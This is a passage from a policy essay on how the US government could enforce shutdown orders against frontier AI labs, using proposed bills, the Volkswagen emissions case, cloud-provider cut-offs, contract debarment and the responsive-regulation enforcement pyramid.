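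Companies often indemnify their officers, which means reimbursing their fines and legal costs. In criminal cases, Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, restricts this to people who acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think their conduct unlawful. An executive who ignored an order addressed to the company would struggle to meet that standard. The lab could still advance the executive's defense costs in return for a promise to repay them if a court found that he didn't qualify for indemnification. Delaware also lets a company insure its officers against liabilities it can't reimburse, although insurers commonly exclude deliberate crimes once a court has established them.

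Convicting the lab itself could expose it to a larger fine than the civil penalty. Federal sentencing law allows a criminal fine of up to twice the offender's gain, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't exempt its own crime from that rule. In the middle case, a lab that defied a provisional order for 45 days would gain $1.24 billion, so the maximum criminal fine would be about $2.5 billion, more than five times the civil maximum for a single violation. But in *Southern Union v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a jury must find any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine. So prosecutors would have to prove the lab's gain beyond reasonable doubt, and any estimate of that gain depends on guesses about what customers would have done.

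### Evidence from corporate crime and Volkswagen

Research offers only modest evidence that punishment alone deters corporate crime. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai compared Australian nursing home managers' beliefs about sanctions with how well their homes followed the rules. Fear of sanctions explained little of the variation in compliance. But the rules in that study were routine care standards, which managers may break through neglect or lack of staff, whereas a lab would have to decide to defy a shutdown order.

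In *What Works?* (2016), Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues reviewed 58 studies and found the most consistent deterrent effect where authorities combined measures such as inspections, penalties and education. Single measures had weaker or less consistent effects. These findings favor using criminal charges alongside fines and court orders, though few of the companies studied had as much to gain as a frontier lab.

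US regulators got Volkswagen to admit cheating on emissions tests by withholding permission to sell future cars, after more than a year of questions had failed. The carmaker had installed software that reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road. Independent road tests exposed high emissions in 2014, but its staff continued to mislead regulators. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, after the EPA and California made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

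In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties. A judge sentenced James Liang, an engineer who had cooperated with investigators, to 40 months in prison, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had misled regulators, to seven years. US prosecutors charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but Germany doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States. A German court began trying him in 2024 and then suspended the trial because of his health. In a separate trial, a German court convicted four former managers in 2025 and gave two of them prison terms.

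The possibility of prison did not stop the Volkswagen fraud, probably because those involved expected to keep it secret. A lab that openly kept selling its model could not expect secrecy, and its leaders would probably be living in the United States. A lab that secretly ran a model for its own research would be more like Volkswagen. The engineers who knew about it would be the government's best potential witnesses, and prosecutors could offer them leniency.

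Volkswagen also shows that insurance can protect the most senior executives from much of the financial loss, although it did not shorten Schmidt's sentence. When the company agreed in 2021 to settle its claims against former executives, insurers were to pay about €270 million and Winterkorn was to pay €11.2 million himself.

Criminal punishment is still slow. Liang received his sentence almost two years after the company's admission, so a conviction would come too late to stop a model in an emergency. An arrest can come much sooner, and executives who know that may obey before prosecutors file charges.

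### Companies that supply the computing power

Most labs depend on other companies for at least some of their data centers. A cloud company that rents chips to a lab can stop a model without the lab's consent by shutting down the machines or closing the lab's account. Under the FRONTIER Act, a shutdown order would bind the cloud company if it knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with the lab. Commerce does not have to publish provisional orders, so it should send the cloud company a copy on the day it serves the lab.

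Renting out servers may or may not count as acting in concert. Federal injunctions already bind outsiders in similar terms, and courts have disagreed about whether those terms cover internet companies. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), an appeals court held that a website was not helping its users defy an injunction merely by leaving their defamatory posts online. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), a New York judge held that an injunction against a pirate music service bound Cloudflare, which knew about the order and was helping to direct visitors to the site. A cloud company running a forbidden model every day looks more like Cloudflare, but Congress could settle the question by naming hosting and computing services in the bill.

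A cloud company has much less reason than the lab to resist. In the middle case, the model under the order brings in $92 million a day. Suppose a cloud company resells 30 percent of that and keeps a fifth of the revenue from those sales, about $5.5 million a day. If its customers moved three-quarters of their spending to other models on the same cloud, obeying would cost it about $1.4 million a day. Even if it expected to pay only 28 cents of each dollar fined, the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine would cost it $2.8 million a day, so it should obey. The same expected penalty is only a tenth of what the lab would gain by disobeying.

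Some cloud companies have a financial interest in the labs they supply. Amazon and Google, for example, provide computing power to Anthropic and have invested in it, so a shutdown could reduce the value of their stakes. A cloud company that rents out thousands of chips also may not know which model is running on each one. Closing the lab's whole account would cut off models that the order allowed, so either the government would need to identify the machines covered by the order, or the lab would have to label them in advance.

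The Kill Switch Act has no clause binding companies that help a lab. But a cloud company that operates a model, sells access to it and earns at least $500 million a year from it would be a covered company under the bill, and Homeland Security could send it a separate order. A company that only rented out the chips would not be covered, although a court's injunction against the lab could bind it under the ordinary federal rules.

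Cutting off computing power is a much weaker threat against a lab that owns its data centers. Google and xAI both own data centers, and xAI also generates some of its own electricity with gas turbines in Southaven. The government would have to rely on the lab's employees to carry out the cut-off or send in court officers. It could also ask suppliers to withhold new chips, but that would not stop a model already running.

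A cut-off of computing power would also fail once a lab had published a model's weights. Strangers who had downloaded copies would generally not be acting in concert with the developer, so a FRONTIER order would not bind them, and fining the developer for failing to recall the copies would accomplish nothing. The government has to act before publication, when an order forbidding the release could still work.

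### Contracts, frozen assets and licenses

Excluding a lab from government contracts could cost it more than the fines. Federal agencies can suspend a contractor while they investigate misconduct and then debar it, usually for up to three years. EPA suspended BP from new federal contracts in November 2012 over the Deepwater Horizon spill and lifted the ban in March 2014. If the lab in the worked example got 2 percent of its revenue from government, losing that business for three years would cost it about $4 billion in sales, worth $2.4 billion at a 60 percent margin. That is nearly twice the lab's gain from 45 days of defiance in the middle case. But agencies that relied on the lab's models would have to replace them, and might press for an exception.

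The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause complicates this, because a lab could argue that an agency canceled its contracts as a second, unauthorized way of restricting the model. The agency would be safer if it cited the lab's disobedience as its reason, since a contractor that defies federal orders is a risk to any customer.

Asset freezes, which Brazil's Supreme Court used against X, would be difficult in the United States. In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal judges generally can't freeze a company's money before judgment just to make sure it can pay a debt. A debt-collection statute gives the government some power to do so, mainly when a debtor is hiding assets or moving them out of reach. The government would have little basis for freezing the assets of a solvent American lab that kept its money in ordinary accounts.

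If a lab needed a license to run a model, it would have to win any dispute with regulators before running it, so delay would hurt the lab instead of helping it. That is why EPA's refusal to approve new diesels put so much pressure on Volkswagen. But licensing would also let officials slow or block useful models without proving that they were dangerous. Neither House bill would require labs to have licenses.

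### Mild and severe sanctions together

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators do most of their work at the base, through persuasion. If a company doesn't respond, they move up to warnings, civil fines and criminal charges, and finally revoke its license. They move back down when the company cooperates.

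| Level | Equivalent for a frontier lab | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Pledges and safety agreements | Voluntary |
| Warning | Notice and a chance to fix the problem before an order | FRONTIER Act |
| Routine fines | Up to $1 million or $2 million a day for breaches of ordinary duties | Both House bills |
| Fines for defying an order | Up to $10 million or $20 million a day | Both House bills |
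| Court order and contempt | Injunction, coercive fines, jail until the lab obeys | FRONTIER Act; less certain under the Kill Switch Act |
| Criminal charges | Up to 10 years in prison | FRONTIER Act |
| Loss of license | Ban on running any frontier model | Neither House bill |

On this theory, severe sanctions make mild ones more effective, because a company has more reason to respond to a warning if it knows a harsher penalty could follow. Having mild sanctions also makes the threat of severe ones more credible. A regulator that can only punish a company by closing it can't plausibly do so over a late report, so the company can safely miss the deadline. If the regulator has already tried warnings and smaller fines, judges and the public are more likely to accept a harsh penalty.

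The lower levels of enforcement can also provide information. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, an outside evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then give the lab a chance to fix the problem, or issue an order immediately if the danger was too close to allow that.

In late 2026 American policy relies mostly on voluntary commitments. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to slow down, and suspended the training of its strongest models. Top AI executives signed an accord on model safety with President Trump on September 29. In the same month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. OpenAI's pause shows that a lab may give up something valuable without facing a fine. But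 OpenAI set the terms of the pause and could end it at any time, which a shutdown order is meant to prevent.

A common objection to the pyramid is that regulators seldom use the penalties at its upper levels, so companies stop fearing them. Prosecutors have reason to hesitate. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had about 28,000 employees in the United States, collapsed after a jury convicted it in 2002, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. A government that relied on a lab's models for defense would be at least as reluctant to put the lab out of business or jail its founders.

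This objection applies less to sanctions that do the government little harm. Ordering a cloud company to cut off computing power, or asking a judge for an injunction, destroys nothing and is easy to reverse. A threat to prosecute whoever keeps a model running after a judge has ordered it off is also fairly believable, because a jury could understand the offense. But the Volkswagen case suggests that prosecutors may find it easier to convict an engineer than a founder, and it would be unfair to imprison only the person who followed instructions and not the one who gave them.

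Climbing the pyramid also takes time. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black point out in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that regulators may need to go straight to the higher levels when the risk is catastrophic. Officials would have to take the slow steps before a shutdown order was needed, while enforcing routine duties such as incident reports. Once an emergency began, the government could serve the order on the lab and its cloud companies together and ask for an injunction the same day. It could save criminal charges for anyone who kept the model running after the judge granted the injunction.
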